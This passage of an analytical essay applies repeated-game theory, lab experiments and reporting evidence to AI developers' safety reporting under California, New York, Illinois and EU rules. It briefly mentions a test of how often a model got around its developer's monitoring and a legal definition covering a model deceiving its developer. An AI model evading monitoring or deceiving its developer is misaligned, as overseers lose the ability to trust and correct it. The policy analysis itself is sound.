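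The auditor could instead warn the developer immediately about urgent faults and hold back the rest, but then the developer would learn something from not being warned. If monthly results are again independent and half of all failures are urgent, hearing nothing by the end of January lowers the chance that the developer failed that month from 10% to 5.3%. Being careless in February would then add only 0.26 to its expected penalty, less than the 0.5 it would gain. So even with this partial warning, a penalty that was just large enough when the developer knew nothing would no longer deter carelessness.

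Two separate sets of tests might work better. The auditor could share the results of one set immediately so that the developer could make repairs, and withhold the results of the other until the report is published. Chan and Zheng's result suggests that this would work only if the shared results revealed little about the withheld ones. But the tests most useful for repairs would probably find the same faults as the withheld set. The developer or its audience would also have to pay for twice as much testing.

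Lizzeri and colleagues find some support for separating the two kinds of information. They show that when workers differ in ability, an employer should generally tell workers about their ability but not whether their past effort succeeded. A worker whose effort would have no value can then stop, while an able one works harder. However, their model assumes that the signals about ability and effort are independent. A failed safety test may reveal both a flaw in the AI model and a lack of care by its developer.

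Other models support telling workers more. *Performance Evaluations over Time* finds that both the firm and the worker prefer an evaluation halfway through a long project, because they learn about progress and can then end the employment. Both gain more when the evaluation reveals more. An AI developer that can withdraw a badly performing model has a similar choice, which it would lose by waiting for the report.

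*Performance Feedback with Career Concerns* (Hansen, 2013) models a worker who wants to impress employers and whose effort depends on past results. The best disclosure policy in the model reveals middling results but hides extreme ones. Applied to AI safety, this policy would hide the worst failures from the people most able to repair them, which only a very large gain in effort could justify.

### What a self-reporting developer can leave out

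A developer that writes its own report may also omit or understate evidence. The all-failures rule is especially easy to defeat this way, because a developer that failed all four tests could escape the penalty by changing only one result. Under monthly reporting, it would have to hide each failure separately.

A rule based on totals is vulnerable to underreporting too. If a careless developer leaves out one incident in ten, its average reported total falls from 30 a quarter to 27, and its chance of reaching the threshold of 34 falls from 26% to 11%. It could do even better by waiting until the end of the quarter and omitting incidents only if the total was too high. With 36 incidents in the log, it would need to reclassify only three as user errors or duplicates to stay below the threshold.

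A long reporting period makes it easier for a developer to keep incidents out of the count by classifying them differently. With immediate notices, the developer must classify January's incident before it knows what will happen in February and March. With a quarterly report, it can classify all the incidents together, knowing exactly how many it needs to exclude.

In *Are Interim Performance Evaluations Optimal when the Evaluations are Subject to Manipulation?*, Jiang studies workers who can alter the reports their employers use to judge them. An interim evaluation makes it easier to provide incentives in the earlier period, because later behaviour can depend on the interim report. Counting the benefits of keeping workers uninformed is therefore enough only when the evaluator sees the true results.

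One remedy is to make the developer send each incident record within a few days to an outside party, which keeps the records sealed and publishes them every quarter. The developer could then no longer rewrite January's record in March, though it could still fail to send one. This would make the reports more honest, but it wouldn't restore the gain from batching, because the developer would still know its own results before publication.

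The outside party also needs a reason to be honest. Fuchs suggests a supervisor on a fixed wage, who gains nothing by rating a worker well or badly. The firm has to pay that wage and guard against bribes. An auditor that the developer hires and can replace isn't quite as neutral, even if its fee for this year's report is fixed, because next year's contract may depend on what it finds.

### When the evidence gets out early

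Sealed evidence may become public before the report is published. An employee may talk to a journalist, an outside researcher may find the same fault, or someone harmed by the product may post about it or sue. These people haven't agreed to wait for the publication date, and some of them need help immediately.

Suppose that half of all failures in the four-month example leak as soon as they occur. If customers react to each leak as they would to a failure in a monthly report, the developer loses an expected 5 for every leaked failure. A careful developer then loses 0.25 a month from leaks alone, two thirds of what batching would save without them. Fear of leaks partly deters carelessness, so customers could halve the penalty attached to the report. Even so, the payoff would be at most 0.69, compared with 0.875 without leaks.

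In theory, customers could agree to ignore leaks. They already expect a careful developer to fail some tests, so a single failure doesn't change what they believe about its conduct. Real customers are less certain about that conduct, and a leaked failure may be the first thing they have heard about a developer's safety work in months. They may also suspect a cover-up, especially if the developer never said when it would publish such information.

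Even if every customer ignored the leaks and waited for the report, the developer would still see the news. If half of all failures leak and no story about January has appeared by the end of the month, the developer can infer that a January failure is less likely, just as it could from an auditor's silence about urgent faults. It then has less reason to be careful in February.

Leaks are most likely when a failure has identifiable victims or is easy for outsiders to reproduce. A death or a large theft of data would probably become public long before a quarterly report. A user who gets a chatbot to give a mildly forbidden answer may tell nobody, and outsiders may never see the result of a sealed test. Batching is therefore more practical for minor failures and sealed tests than for serious incidents, provided that the developer doesn't see the results early.

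## Evidence from experiments and from reporting in other industries

The proofs behind batching assume that players know each other's strategies and calculate correctly. Laboratory experiments can show whether ordinary people behave as the proofs predict. Air pollution records and company accounts show how organisations respond to real reporting schedules. None of this evidence comes from AI developers, so applying it to them is again an inference.

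### Fast reactions when the evidence is perfect

In *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012), Friedman and Oprea varied how often players could change their choices. Students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played more than thirty 60-second prisoner's dilemmas per session, changing partners after each one. In the continuous version, they could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and each saw the other's choice almost instantly. A second version divided the minute into eight equal parts, and players saw the other's choice only at the end of each part. In a third, each player made one choice for the whole minute.

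Once behaviour had settled, pairs in the continuous version cooperated with each other nearly 80% of the time on average. The figure was about 30% with eight parts and zero with a single choice. Friedman and Oprea then ran sessions with two to sixty parts, and cooperation rose almost in a straight line as the parts became shorter.

Because every game had a known end, standard theory predicts no cooperation. Players should defect in the last part, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the one before, and so on back to the start. But players lose little by ignoring this logic when they can react quickly. Players get 10 points for mutual cooperation, y for mutual defection, and x for defecting against a cooperator. A player who cooperates until the last of T parts, unless the other defects first, gets at most (x + y − 10)/T points less per part than the best possible reply. In the hardest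 version, with x = 18 and y = 8, this maximum loss is 2 points per part with eight parts and 0.27 with sixty.

The experiment changed the timing of information and the timing of choices together, so it didn't vary reporting alone. Its result agrees with the earlier calculation for perfect evidence, in which shorter lags make cheating less attractive. It can't test the case for batching, because careful players were never penalized by mistake.

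### Slower reactions when the evidence is noisy

In *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019) added noise to what players could observe. At Tilburg University, 288 subjects played in pairs as two firms selling the same product. Each firm chose to make three or four units. The pair earned the most when both firms made three, but each firm could earn more by secretly making a fourth. Subjects saw only the market price, which depended on total output and a random shock.

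The subjects had to keep their chosen output for one, two or three periods, depending on the session, and they saw the prices when they could next change it. Of the five meanings of "less frequent", this design mainly corresponds to the one in which a developer changes its conduct less often, although the subjects also received prices in bundles.

Collusion was possible only with the two-period commitment, according to the theory of frequent play. A one-period commitment gave the firms too little evidence to judge each other fairly, and a three-period commitment left cheating unpunished for too long.

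| Periods before output could change | Cooperation without chat | Cooperation with chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 70% |
| 2 | 24% | 74% |
| 3 | 23% | 66% |

Without communication, the length of the commitment made no significant difference to cooperation. Bigoni and colleagues suspected that the subjects couldn't coordinate, since never cooperating is also an equilibrium. They ran further sessions in which each pair could chat for two minutes before starting, and cooperation roughly tripled at every length.

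When participants could chat, cooperation was slightly higher with the two-period commitment than with one or three periods, but the difference in raw averages was not significant. By chance, games with the two-period commitment also lasted longer, and longer games had lower average cooperation. After adjusting for game length, Bigoni and colleagues estimate that cooperation was 11 percentage points higher with two periods than with one, and 13 points higher than with three.

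The experiment was a demanding test of the theory because the incentives hardly differed across the three lengths. By the paper's numbers, the best available penalty is always within 10% of the temptation to cheat. It is slightly too weak at one and three periods and just strong enough at two. Bigoni and colleagues acknowledge that the incentives may not have varied enough to produce strong effects.

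For AI, these findings give limited support to the idea that an intermediate reporting interval can be best when evidence is noisy, and much stronger support to the idea that the parties need to agree in advance on how to interpret the evidence.

### The closest test of batching

Bigoni and colleagues suggest an experiment that would fix how often players can change their actions and vary only how often information arrives. Evdokimov and Rahman had already run a similar experiment, which they presented at a conference in Paris in 2015. In that experiment, mentioned earlier, delay reduced cooperation.

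The participants were 248 undergraduates at the University of Minnesota, matched in anonymous pairs. Each period lasted 0.15 seconds, and players could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked. Each player earned 15 points a period if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 20 and the other earned nothing. A random draw ended the match, after 700 periods (105 seconds) on average.

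Players couldn't see each other's choices or their own earnings. They saw only a line on the screen that moved one step up or down each period. It moved up with 75% probability if both cooperated and 50% if either defected. A downward step was therefore twice as likely after a defection, but it didn't show who had defected.

In some sessions the line moved in real time. In others, players saw nothing for 15 seconds and then received the results of all 100 periods, in five pieces covering three seconds each. This batching satisfies most of the premises of the 1991 argument, since the errors were independent, both players received the evidence together, and a return to mutual defection hurt them both.

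The theory predicts a large benefit from batching. With live results, the earlier formula π − g/(L − 1) caps each player's average at 15 − 5/(2 − 1) = 10 points per period. With batches of 100, the pair could cooperate until a batch contained 37 or more downward steps, and then stop cooperating for good with a probability of about 72%. If both players always cooperated, only about 0.5% of batches would reach that cutoff, so each player would average about 14.7 points per period.

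Evdokimov and Rahman found the opposite effect:

| Outcome | Live results, no messages | Estimated effect of batching |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cooperation | 56% | −10 points |
| Time both players cooperated | 33% | −9 points |
| Time both players defected | 24% | +6 points |
| Average payoff per period | 9.9 | −1.25 |

The estimates in the last column combine sessions with and without messages between players. The estimate for individual cooperation is based on six sessions with batching and thirteen without, and has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The increase in mutual defection is weaker evidence because it is significant only at the 10% level. But an earlier pilot with 66 students and different payoffs also found that delay reduced earnings.

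Much of the difference in cooperation was already present in the first period. When Evdokimov and Rahman controlled for each pair's first-period choices, the estimated effect of batching on mutual cooperation fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. Batching therefore seems to have acted more by discouraging people from starting to cooperate than by weakening cooperation that had begun.

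One proposed explanation is that delay makes it harder for players to learn what kind of partner they have. A player who cooperates with a constant defector loses 2 points a period. With live results, the player can tell a cooperator from a defector nine times out of ten after about 30 periods, losing about 60 points. With batched results, the player must wait 100 periods and loses 200 points. The extra loss is small compared with what a cooperative match could earn, but a player who expects to meet many defectors might not risk it.

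The theory leaves out this problem because it starts with players already in a cooperative equilibrium. A new AI developer's customers may be more like the students, since they don't yet know whether the developer intends to keep its promises. Reporting results promptly could help start the relationship, even if reporting them in batches would work better later. The experiment didn't test switching from one schedule to the other.

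Evdokimov and Rahman also let players send structured messages before each block. A player could announce how often they would cooperate and how a score above or below a chosen number would change their behaviour in the next block, which was enough to state a cutoff rule for reading a batch. Messages raised cooperation by about 11 percentage points overall. But pairs with messages and batches averaged only about 10 points per player, while pairs with messages and live results earned significantly more than 10. The theory puts the ceiling for live results at 10 even when players can exchange messages, so it explained neither group's results.

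A further set of sessions slowed each period to one second and kept the results live. Players can react to every result at that pace, whereas at 0.15 seconds they can't, so in practice they keep the same conduct for several periods. The slower pace had no significant effect on cooperation. This result therefore doesn't support the theoretical claim that being unable to react immediately can help when evidence is noisy.

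### Whether people use strict batch penalties

The all-failures rule, which penalises a batch only if every result in it is bad, would not have worked in the Minnesota game. Evdokimov and Rahman calculate that with batches of 20 periods, the rule would deter cheating only if matches lasted more than 1,000 years on average. The matches averaged 105 seconds, so by their formula the rule could deter cheating only with batches of five periods or fewer, or at most three quarters of a second. Players who saw 100 results at a time therefore needed a more moderate cutoff.

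Players did respond to the evidence. In the batched sessions without messages, each extra net upward step in one block raised a player's cooperation in the next by about half a percentage point. A cooperating pair could expect a net rise of 50 steps, while a pair with a constant defector could expect no net rise. That 50-step difference would change cooperation in the next block by about 26 percentage points. Players responded about as strongly when they saw results live.

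This is a much milder reaction than ending the relationship. Evdokimov and Rahman's estimate assumes a linear response, so it can't show whether some players used a cutoff. But if people reduced their cooperation in proportion to the number of bad results, batching would have brought no benefit, because each bad result would have reduced cooperation by the same amount regardless of the other results, as it would have if players had seen them one at a time.

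People can use strict penalties when the evidence seems conclusive. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, asked 144 students at the University of Konstanz to play a prisoner's dilemma with a public signal about each player. Each signal was wrong 20% of the time. In one version, the two signals always matched if the players made the same choice, so a mismatch proved that one had cooperated and the other had defected. In the other version, the errors were independent, so the signals could differ even when both players had made the same choice.

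More than half of the subjects in the first version used strategies that depended on whether the signals matched. Most of them followed a grim rule, defecting for the rest of the game after a mismatch. But this version produced no more cooperation than the other. The grim rule led to many punishments, while players in the other version, where errors were independent, were more willing to overlook a bad signal.

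People were also lenient with noisy evidence in other experiments. In the Tilburg chats, players discussed waiting for better evidence before punishing a low price in 18.5% of games when they could change output every period, compared with 4.8% when they could change it only every three periods. "If you get a loss its the shock not me", one subject wrote. When output could change every one or two periods, pairs that discussed leniency cooperated for longer before the first defection. The players chose what to discuss, so this doesn't prove that the promise of leniency caused the longer cooperation.

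In theory, leniency is a poor substitute for batching, because the players still see each result early. But the Tilburg subjects used leniency to cope better with prompt evidence. An AI developer's audience might likewise treat isolated minor incidents as normal, so the developer would not have to delay its reports.

Such understandings seem to need regular conversation. In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2018) studied 458 participants in an experiment later published in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024). They compared games with no chat, games with a two-minute chat at the start, and games with that opening chat plus a 40-second chat before every later round. In some games players could see each other's choices, and in others they saw only signals that were wrong 10% of the time.

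When players saw only noisy signals of each other's choices, an initial chat raised cooperation, but cooperation soon declined. It was high and stable only when players could chat before every round. The additional chats helped much less when players could see each other's choices directly. Communication also made players more lenient and more willing to resume cooperation after a punishment.

Dvorak and Fehrler explain part of the difficulty by calculating how much trust cooperation requires. They assume that every possible partner either always defects or cooperates until the first bad signal. Starting to cooperate is then worthwhile if at least 40% of partners are the cooperative kind when choices are visible, or at least 76% when public signals are noisy.

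All of these signals still arrived every round, so neither Konstanz experiment tested less frequent reporting in any of its five meanings. The finding that regular talk helps might be a reason for an AI developer and its audience to stay in contact while results are sealed. But when each player held private evidence, many participants truthfully revealed it in the chat. Conversations that build trust could therefore also reveal evidence that batching requires to be hidden from everyone.

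### Air monitors that run every sixth day

Many US monitors for airborne particles collect a sample only once every six days, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite measurements to compare pollution near these monitors on sampling days with pollution on the days between.

The air was significantly worse when the monitors were off. Zou attributes the gap to short-term cuts in pollution on sampling days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on sampling days, which suggests that local governments, which have their own reasons to avoid a violation, helped coordinate the cuts.

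The monitors took no readings on the days between samples, so there was nothing to publish later and the study doesn't count against batching. It does show a risk in calling less frequent testing "periodic reporting". If an auditor tested an AI developer's safeguards on one announced day each quarter, the developer could strengthen them for that day and relax them afterwards. Unannounced dates would make this harder, as would an automatic log covering the whole quarter.

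The comparison is weaker for safeguards that a developer can't change quickly. A factory may be able to postpone some emissions until the next day, but a developer can't retrain a large AI model overnight. It could still change its filters, its staffing or the version of the model it gives the auditor.

### Quarterly company accounts

Financial reporting offers natural experiments in which large companies changed how often they reported. In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018) studied US companies that moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. They compared changes in these companies' investment with changes at other companies over the same period.

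More frequent reporting was associated with a large fall in investment. Kraft and colleagues conclude that short-sighted management is the most likely reason. Investment often lowers profits now and raises them later, so managers who must show results every quarter may put it off.

These managers seem to have changed their behaviour to improve the next report, which is a different problem from the mistaken penalties that batching addresses. An AI developer could respond similarly to frequent safety scores, by fixing faults that show up in the next score and neglecting research that would take two years to produce results. But a company can also invest less because it has become more disciplined about spending, so lower investment doesn't necessarily mean less care.

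More recently, the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish quarterly updates from 2007 to 2014. *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2017) found no significant effect on investment when the rule began. After the rule ended, investment did not differ significantly between companies that stopped the updates and those that continued. Fewer than 10% had stopped by the end of 2015.

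The British rule was a weaker change than the American one, because a company could comply with a short written statement instead of full accounts. The companies that later stopped did so by choice, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. There were also so few of them that a moderate effect would have been hard to detect. The two studies' results may differ partly because they covered different kinds of report in different periods.

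In September 2025, President Trump called for US companies to report every six months instead of every quarter. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial reporting, said it was making the proposal a priority. Half-yearly accounts would come out later and contain less detail, since one total would replace two quarterly ones. Data from such a change would therefore combine the effect of releasing information in batches with the effect of summarising it.

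Company accounts also don't meet the assumption that nobody sees the evidence early. Managers know how sales are going long before investors do and can use that knowledge to adjust both their conduct and the figures. The accounts also contain little direct information about safety, and an AI developer's incidents need not appear in its securities filings.

### How close the evidence comes to an AI developer's care

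| Study | What became less frequent | Noisy evidence? | Conduct measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Oprea | Changes in conduct | No | Cooperation between two students |
| Bigoni and colleagues | Changes in conduct, with bundled prices | Yes | Collusion between two students |
| Evdokimov and Rahman | Release, in batches | Yes | Cooperation between two students |
| Zou | Collection | Not the issue studied | Pollution in many US cities |
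| Kraft and colleagues | Release and detail | Yes | Investment by US companies |
| Nallareddy and colleagues | Release and detail | Yes | Investment by UK companies |

None of these studies isolates the effect of delaying noisy evidence about one firm's care. Evdokimov and Rahman come closest, but both of their players could cheat, and the signal didn't show which one had. Their subjects also had only seconds to interpret each batch of signals, whereas an AI developer's customers or regulator could study a bundled report for weeks.

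A more direct experiment would have one seller choose how careful to be and a series of buyers decide whether to buy. An outside tester would produce the same noisy results in every session and release them either immediately or in sealed batches. Buyers in some sessions could agree on a cutoff in advance. For now, the theory suggests that batching can help in the right conditions, but the nearest experiment casts doubt on whether people will use it well.

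## Periodic compliance reports and annual framework reviews

A bundled report can support more cooperation only if it contains evidence of how careful the developer was and reaches someone who can act on it. Three US states have passed laws that require large AI developers to report on a schedule. California's is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice accept similar duties, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has set its own schedule. The laws do not mention the 1991 theorem, so applying it to these duties is an inference.

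### What developers must report, and when

California's law applies most fully to large frontier developers. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines them as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

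The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. From 2027, that office must send lawmakers and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about serious incidents.

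New York's RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, imposes nearly the same duties, but a developer needs the state's agreement to depart from the quarterly schedule. The National Law Review reports that current guidance requires developers to submit each summary within 30 days of the quarter's end. An assessment finished on 1 January could therefore reach the state as late as 30 April. The summaries go to a new office, DIGIT, which opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

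Illinois's governor signed the state's law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It also requires a yearly framework review. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls.

Under the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, signatories with the most advanced models assess their own safety frameworks at least every twelve months. They also send a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office before releasing such a model, and generally update the report every six months for their most capable models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own framework for severe risks, commits the company to publishing Risk Reports every three to six months.

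| Duty | Interval | Recipient | Public? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California framework review | At least yearly, with changes published within 30 days | Everyone | Yes | January 2026 |
| California internal-use summary | Three months, or another schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services | No | January 2026 |
| California state report on incidents | Yearly | Legislature and governor | Anonymised totals | 1 January 2027 |
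| New York framework review | At least yearly, with changes published within 30 days | Everyone | Yes | 1 January 2027 |
| New York internal-use summary | Quarterly, within 30 days of quarter end | DIGIT | No | 1 January 2027 |
| New York state report on incidents | Yearly | Governor and legislative leaders | Anonymised totals | 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois framework review | At least yearly, with changes published within 30 days | Everyone | Yes | 1 January 2027 |
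| Illinois independent audit | Yearly | Set by the law's reporting rules | Yes, under the law's publication rules | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if later |
| EU framework assessment | At least every 12 months | AI Office | Summary of the framework where needed | August 2025 |
| EU Model Report | Before release, then generally every six months for the most capable models | AI Office | Summary where needed | August 2025 |
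| Anthropic Risk Report | Three to six months | Everyone | Yes, with redactions | February 2026 |

### Why reviewing a framework is not reviewing conduct

A yearly framework review examines the developer's written promise. California's and New York's review rules don't require the developer to report whether it kept that promise during the past year. A careless developer can publish a framework as good as a careful one's, perhaps by copying it. A good framework therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it provides almost no evidence of care under any reporting schedule.

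The review also lets the developer change the standard for judging its conduct. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to hold back any model that gives dangerous help on more than 5 of 100 test questions, and a new model does so on 8. Releasing the model would break the promise, but the developer could avoid this by raising the limit to 10 before release and publishing a justification. Under the 30-day rule, some customers might be using the model before they could read about the new limit, although the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time of release.

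To prevent this, the audience could judge each year's conduct by the framework in force when the year began. The developer could still change its promise for the following year, but the change wouldn't excuse an earlier breach.

A weakened promise is clear rather than noisy evidence, because anyone who compares the two versions can see that the limit rose from 5 to 10. The 30-day rule therefore suits such a change better than saving all the year's changes for the annual review.

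Both states also regulate conduct by requiring developers to comply with their frameworks and forbidding materially false or misleading statements about compliance. But a developer that broke its framework could stay silent about it without violating the ban on false statements, so its customers would have to learn of the breach some other way.

Under the European code, a signatory's yearly assessment must also cover any failures to follow its framework since the last assessment, with the reasons. This is a report on conduct, but the developer writes it about itself and sends it to the AI Office, not to customers.

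The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will work with DIGIT to review the frameworks that companies submit. Its experts might recognise when a small change of wording weakens a promise. The centre will also evaluate advanced AI systems independently, which could provide evidence of what developers have done.

### Reports that developers write about themselves

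The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk look more like the batched reports in the theory, because they come on a regular schedule and a risk assessment can contain noisy evidence of how careful the developer is. For example, a test might show how often a model got around the developer's monitoring while writing code for the company.

But the developer carries out the assessment and reads the results first, which removes the gain from batching. A summary also leaves out detail, so the state may be unable to tell whether a favourable conclusion rests on one test or fifty. The duty applies to "any" assessment, so it sets how often a developer must report but not how often it must test. A developer that assessed its internal risks less often would have less to summarise.

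Customers, investors and the public can't respond to these summaries because both states keep them confidential. California's bill originally required public disclosure of internal-use assessments, but amendments replaced this with confidential summaries, according to a California Legislature analysis. Confidentiality may protect trade secrets and security, but it limits the audience to a single government office.

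That office can act only if the law gives it a suitable penalty. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to send a required document, making a misleading statement and failing to follow the developer's own framework. An honest summary that describes a serious risk isn't a violation in itself.

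These fines are also small for companies of this size. If breaking its framework raises a developer's chance of a first fine by 10 percentage points, the expected penalty from a $1 million fine rises by only $100,000. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in that much in less than two hours. Enforcement may improve, since New York announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. But for now the main deterrent is probably lost trust, which depends on customers finding out. Lost trust also destroys value for both sides, so the premise about penalties probably holds even though other premises don't.

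Waiting to report may cause harm if an assessment reveals a fault that could hurt people outside the company. Separate deadlines for serious incidents cover some of these cases, but a worrying test result may not qualify as an incident.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are public, so customers can act on them, and the policy provides for outside reviewers in some cases. But the reports are meant to assess the overall risk from the company's models, not to list every failure in the period. The interval between reports is also flexible, so if one hasn't appeared after four months, customers can't tell whether Anthropic is following its normal schedule or holding back bad results. If the date were fixed, a delay would give customers some reason to suspect bad results.

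The European Model Reports have a clearer schedule, but they too begin with the developer's own account. The AI Office can follow up on what it reads, while customers see at most a summary.

### Anonymised totals can't show who was careless

The yearly state reports contain evidence about incidents, but they combine the data from all developers and remove the developers' names. This doesn't weaken the state's own monitoring, because the state keeps the individual reports, but customers can't use the published totals to decide which developers to trust.

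An example shows how much the names can matter. Suppose ten developers have the payoffs and serious-incident rates used earlier: one incident every ten years with care and one every two years without. Each developer sets its level of care once a year.

| | Named developers | Industry total only |
|---|---|---|
| When customers consider a penalty | A developer has two or more incidents | All developers together have three or more |
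| Who suffers it | That developer | All ten developers |
| Chance if everyone is careful | 0.5% | 8.0% |
| Chance if one developer is careless | 9.0% for that developer | 16.7% |
| Payoff for very patient parties | 0.97 | 0.53 |

Carelessness raises a developer's risk of penalty by almost the same amount under either rule, but careful developers face far more mistaken penalties when customers see only the total.

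The definition of a critical safety incident also limits what these reports can contain. In both states, the term covers theft of a model's internal settings, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It would not normally cover a user tricking a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer. The reports therefore leave out the frequent minor failures for which batching would be most useful.

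### Illinois's annual audits

An independent audit comes closer to having an outside party collect the evidence. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting how companies manage risk to showing that their processes work as intended. SB 315 sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest and on publishing their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also covers access to and retention of audit results, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

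Neither California nor New York requires such an audit. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of California's bill would have required annual audits but delayed them until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

The benefits of batching in an annual audit depend on how many separate results the audit contains. If the auditor gives one verdict a year, and fails 10% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones, the likelihood ratio is 2. With π = 1 and g = 0.5, the best payoff is then 0.5, the same as with the monthly tests in the first example. The longer interval brings no gain here because each report contains only one result.

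Suppose the auditor runs a test with those failure rates every month, seals the results, and publishes all twelve at the end of the year. Customers consider ending the relationship after four or more failures. A careful developer has that many in 2.6% of years, and one that is careless all year has that many in 20.5%. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the payoff is about 0.84, and the rule works at rates of up to about 12%. An annual report can therefore work well if the parties are fairly patient, the twelve results are independent, and the developer doesn't see them early.

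The second condition would be hard to meet in an ordinary compliance audit. Auditors usually ask staff for documents and discuss problems with them, so the developer learns much of what the auditors find. The audit would still make the developer's claims more reliable, which is valuable even if it brings none of the gain from delay.

### What happened to 307 AI incidents in company filings

Securities filings show how much detail periodic reports can leave out. Companies listed on US stock exchanges publish annual and quarterly reports, and current reports on major events. They must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, but no general rule required them to report AI incidents during the period researchers have studied.

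Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, traced publicly known incidents into these filings. They began with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports. They could match 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. Alphabet accounted for 86, Meta for 81, Tesla for 36 and Microsoft for 35. For each incident, they searched the company's filings over the next twelve months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found:

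| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related legal consequence only | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only seven incidents, or 2.3%, led to a disclosure that an investor could trace to the event or its legal consequences. The general language matched both the incident's technology and its type of harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of the two in the other 194.

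Most of the seven incidents had become expensive or led to legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing its algorithm-driven business of buying and selling homes. General Motors reported $478 million in restructuring costs connected with its self-driving car unit, Cruise. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or harmful content led to a traceable disclosure, nor did any of the 57 involving generative AI errors.

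A poor search doesn't seem to explain the result. Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the undisclosed incidents in full and found no missed disclosures. The count of seven is less certain, because a second coder disagreed with the classification of all three legal-consequence cases. Resolving those disagreements differently would leave between five and seven disclosures.

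Waiting longer made little difference. The share of incidents without a traceable disclosure fell from 99.0% after six months to 97.7% after twelve, and stayed there at eighteen months and two years. If the companies had only delayed the information, more of it should have appeared later. Most of the incidents never appeared in the filings, which fits the distinction between delaying evidence and summarising it.

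A company could legally leave an incident out, because many incidents may not matter to investors. Some incidents may have appeared on company websites or in press releases, which Chincholikar and Chawla didn't search. They also excluded private companies, including private AI developers.

A larger study finds a similar gap. *Whose Risks Count?*, a preprint by Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), compared 1,901 incidents with the companies' filings before and after each one. It used AI models to classify both by type of risk, and checked samples against human coding. For half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next periodic filing. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves, and only 1% of all incidents led to revised risk language that mentioned the incident.

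Filings covered the right type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of wider social harms, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that rules based on investors' interests capture harm to other people only when it becomes a financial risk for the company. A regulator or customer who relied on these filings would therefore learn mainly about the risks that matter to investors.

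The share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. But a company's warning isn't evidence of its care if it publishes the same warning whether or not it has had an incident.

Incomplete reports could greatly reduce cooperation. Suppose again that a careful developer averages 100 minor incidents a year and a careless one 120, and that each sets its level of care once a year. With a complete count, customers could consider a penalty at 118 or more, which a careful developer reaches in about 4% of years and a careless one in about 58%. The payoff for very patient parties would be 0.96. If the report included only 2.3% of incidents, chosen at random, the averages would be 2.3 and 2.8. Careful developers would reach a cutoff of six in 3.0% of years and careless ones in 6.2%. The payoff would fall to 0.53, and the relationship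 would have to be worth about 16 years of profit instead of one. Real omissions aren't random, so the reported cases would probably be even less useful for judging everyday care.

### What a useful periodic report would contain

Periodic disclosure can be much more specific than this. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. The evidence is limited to mines and doesn't compare periodic with immediate disclosure, but it suggests that a scheduled report can affect conduct when it contains a company's actual record.

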